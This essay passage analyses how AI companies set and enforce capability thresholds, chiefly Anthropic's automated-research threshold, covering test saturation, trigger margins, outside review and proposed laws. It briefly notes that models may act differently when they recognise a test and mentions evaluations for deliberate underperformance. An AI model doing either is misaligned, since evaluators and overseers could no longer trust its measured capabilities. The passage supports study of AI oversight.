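The research tests had the same problem. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The model scored near the maximum on the tests, so Anthropic relied largely on a staff survey and on judgement. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted the conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate.

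Anthropic had prepared for this sensibly. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It kept the promise with Opus 4.6, so it was already doing some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

OpenAI went further with cyberattacks in 2026, when test results and expert assessments led it to announce that it "cannot rule out" critical abilities. It treated that uncertainty as a reason to act. Under such a rule, a saturated test sets off the trigger instead of disabling it. The rule also gives companies a reason to build harder tests, since only better tests can show that a model is still below the threshold. The drawback is that weak tests may trigger safety measures for a model that lacks critical abilities.

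Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges.

### How early a trigger has to fire

Physicists want ignition, so they lose little by measuring it late. NIF's researchers could spend weeks analysing a shot before announcing that it had ignited, and if their instruments had missed the ignition, they could have fired another shot. But safeguards against a dangerous AI ability have to be in place before a model reaches it, so the trigger has to be set well below the dangerous level.

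The size of the margin depends on how much models improve between tests. With t for the gap in months and d for the doubling time, the time horizon grows by a factor of:

growth = 2^(t / d)

At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, a six-month gap gives 2^(6 / 3.6), or about 3.2.

| Gap | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
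|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at a horizon of 100 hours. A company that tests every six months has to act at about 32 hours, or a model could pass 100 before the next test. If new safeguards take another six months to build, the company has to start at 10 hours. The measured horizon could also be too low by a factor of 2.3, an error that ErnestScribbler found possible in METR's figures. Allowing for this lowers the trigger to about 4 hours, which the best models reached in late 2025. If the measurement turned out to be accurate, the company would have acted about 16 months before models became dangerous, and would be maintaining expensive safeguards long before they were needed.

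A company can remove most of that margin by testing more often and preparing the safeguards in advance. If it tests monthly and has the safeguards ready, it could set the trigger at about 36 hours, with the same allowance for measurement error.

Under Anthropic's first policy, tests were supposed to give warning while the dangerous level was still an explicit margin away, set at a sixfold increase in effective compute. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, that margin lasts almost ten months. If progress is twice as fast, it lasts less than five. A fixed margin in compute therefore gives people less time to react when progress speeds up.

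Anthropic couldn't make this margin work. When it reviewed its first year, it found that the tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict such buffers with its techniques. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic ways of getting the best performance out of a model, which can make the model look safer than it is. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with a requirement for informal estimates of how further progress would affect the results. It also lengthened the test interval from three months to six, because teams had been rushing. Rushed tests are a problem, but six months was a long interval even then, and models now improve about twice as fast.

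Version 3.4 requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model that staff start using the day after that date could wait about seven months for the next report. The time horizons METR measures would grow nearly fourfold in that time. To prevent such a delay, Anthropic promises a separate analysis if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. The analysis is due within 30 days of that determination, so the protection depends on Anthropic noticing the difference promptly.

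### The November crossing

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share sale to declare that the AI research threshold had been met (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on an acceleration it only expects.

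A company can build in a margin by acting on expectations. A benchmark can show that progress has sped up only after researchers have trained the better models, so a company that waits for the benchmark will be late. Anthropic warned in its first prospectus in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

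The declaration may still have come late. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report found it plausible that the company had crossed what METR calls its "early warning threshold" by 15 July, though according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. If Anthropic had crossed by then, it declared the crossing almost four months late, long enough for time horizons to double. Cotra, reading METR's broader assessment on 6 November, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed.

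Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic didn't identify the future models in the filing or state how much acceleration it expects from them. The public learned from this filing, which was written for investors, that an important safety trigger had fired. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

### What happens when the trigger fires

Anthropic's original policy required the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or had the required safeguards.

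Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. The argument is serious, but any company that is ahead can use it to justify staying ahead.

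Version 3.4 therefore separates what Anthropic plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers and its own employees could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to this standard alone. It plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, assess its models' alignment systematically, and get better at finding ways around its own safeguards.

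These are useful measures, but most are projects that Anthropic was pursuing anyway, and none requires it to stop or slow down. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached the last goal, for its safeguards against biological weapons, on 6 October. This was almost three months ahead of schedule and before it declared the threshold met.

Crossing the threshold has two firmer consequences. If a risk report covers a model over the threshold and the public version leaves out important parts, an outside reviewer must see the full report, except material that Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. A similar promise applies if all the relevant competitors have strong safety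 measures. But competitors keep their best models secret, so Anthropic may rarely have good enough evidence to trigger either promise.

OpenAI's framework is stricter as written. A model at the "high" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "critical" level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. These have been the only two levels since OpenAI stopped distinguishing low from medium risk in 2025, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI doesn't define which safeguards would be adequate at the critical level. OpenAI could develop a model that crosses the threshold, decide that its existing precautions are sufficient, and continue without breaking its own rule.

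### Who checks

At both companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI relies on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of its own leaders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on each risk report, then share it with the board and the trust that helps oversee the company. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report violations anonymously.

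Anthropic has the more detailed rules for outside review. Reviewers must have no financial stake in the company, must not depend on its continued business, and may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. They must also judge whether the redactions were reasonable. Actual reviews have been more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report. Its terms let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. But METR's larger study of research acceleration was published without most of its best evidence.

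OpenAI's checks are weakest for AI research. According to the same critique of its red line, outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological risk, cyberattacks and deliberate underperformance, but not for self-improvement. The critique proposes that independent bodies decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the companies have too much money at stake. That would help with the conflict of interest, but an independent body would still have to interpret the same vague wording.

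### The price of a false alarm

A trigger can fail by missing a dangerous model or by stopping a harmless one. Suppose that a miss would cost 20 times as much as a needless delay. With p for the probability that the model is dangerous, delaying is the better choice whenever:

20 · p > 1 − p

This is true for any p above 1/21, or about 5%. The company should therefore delay even when the model is probably harmless, and when p is near 5%, about 19 alarms in 20 would be false. If a miss would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should delay at any probability above about 1%. Nobody knows the true ratio, but for a global catastrophe it is surely large.

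This is why "we can't rule it out" is a better standard for a trigger than "we have shown that it is dangerous". But the calculation treats each decision separately, and the harm from false alarms accumulates. After several delays that turn out to be unnecessary, employees and investors will want a higher threshold. They may be right, as Anthropic probably was when it demoted its autonomy threshold in 2024, but outsiders can't tell whether a company is correcting a bad threshold or abandoning an inconvenient one.

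In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, companies will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. If a model stays below the threshold but is obviously dangerous, he expects them to act anyway. He would still like them to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count. Doing so is burdensome in the individual case, but a company that makes exceptions when it feels sure will also make them when its confidence is mistaken.

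### A delay without a trigger

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

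The delay came 20 days after Anthropic declared its research threshold met, but Amodei did not attribute the delay to the threshold and said no incident had prompted it. The policy did not require the delay either. Since April, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

So the clearest slowdown came from the judgement of the company's leaders. They can respond to a general worry that no test captures, and they don't have to wait for the next risk report. But outsiders can't tell what would make the company delay again or what result would justify ending the delay. A different chief executive, or the same one under more pressure from investors, could make the opposite choice without breaking any rule.

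The training delay will probably have a small effect on progress. At METR's current rate, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks, but the delay will hold progress back by much less than that, because the research continues and so do Anthropic's competitors. In December, the AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The main benefit would have to come from the security and alignment work done in the meantime.

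Anthropic may turn such decisions into rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a policy on the pace of research because rules about releasing dangerous models may not be enough.

### Laws that name abilities

Existing laws use training compute to decide which developers to regulate. Some proposals would restrict particular abilities instead. Amodei wants legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", together with risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and broader controls on the pace of AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits.

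Unlike a compute threshold, a ban on an ability keeps the same target as algorithms improve, and it also covers small models trained on the outputs of larger ones.

But a court or regulator still has to decide whether a particular system has the ability. In November, Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* argued that the bill would cover systems that already exist. "Recursive self-improvement" is just as open to dispute. Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind already credits it with some of the lab's recent gains, so a loosely worded ban could cover ordinary use of coding agents. A narrow ban might apply only once people had stopped contributing altogether. A speed limit would need an agreed measure of speed, such as growth in effective compute, which researchers can estimate only roughly. A law that names an ability therefore has the same problems as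 a company's threshold, and changing it also takes an act of Congress.

### Fixed rules or case-by-case reports

People who favour fixed triggers want companies to commit before they have a valuable model to lose. A fixed rule also lets outsiders plan around it and check whether the company kept its word. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic, by rewriting the policy, broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In reply to this kind of criticism, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors made none. That is true, but a commitment is weak if the company can drop it when it becomes hard to keep.

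Anthropic argues for risk reports on the grounds that fixed rules imply more precision than anyone has. Tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or be needlessly strict, and the best tests change too often to write into a policy. A report can also cover how a model's abilities combine with its safeguards. A model that could help make a weapon is less dangerous if almost nobody can get it to do so, and a single capability score doesn't measure that. The history of the AI research threshold supports Anthropic's argument. If the February wording had been binding, two honest people could have disagreed about whether the company had to stop.

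The weakness of the reports is that the company judges its own argument under commercial pressure, and no score would require it to reach an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

The two approaches work better together. No current measure of AI research is reliable enough to be the sole basis for making a company stop, but several are good enough to trigger an outside review. In version 3.4, Anthropic suggests that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences. For example, a company whose models reach 80% on its research tests could be required to give an independent reviewer access to its internal data within 30 days. Such a threshold would be crude and would often trigger a review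 too soon, but a false alarm would take up only a few weeks of the reviewer's time.
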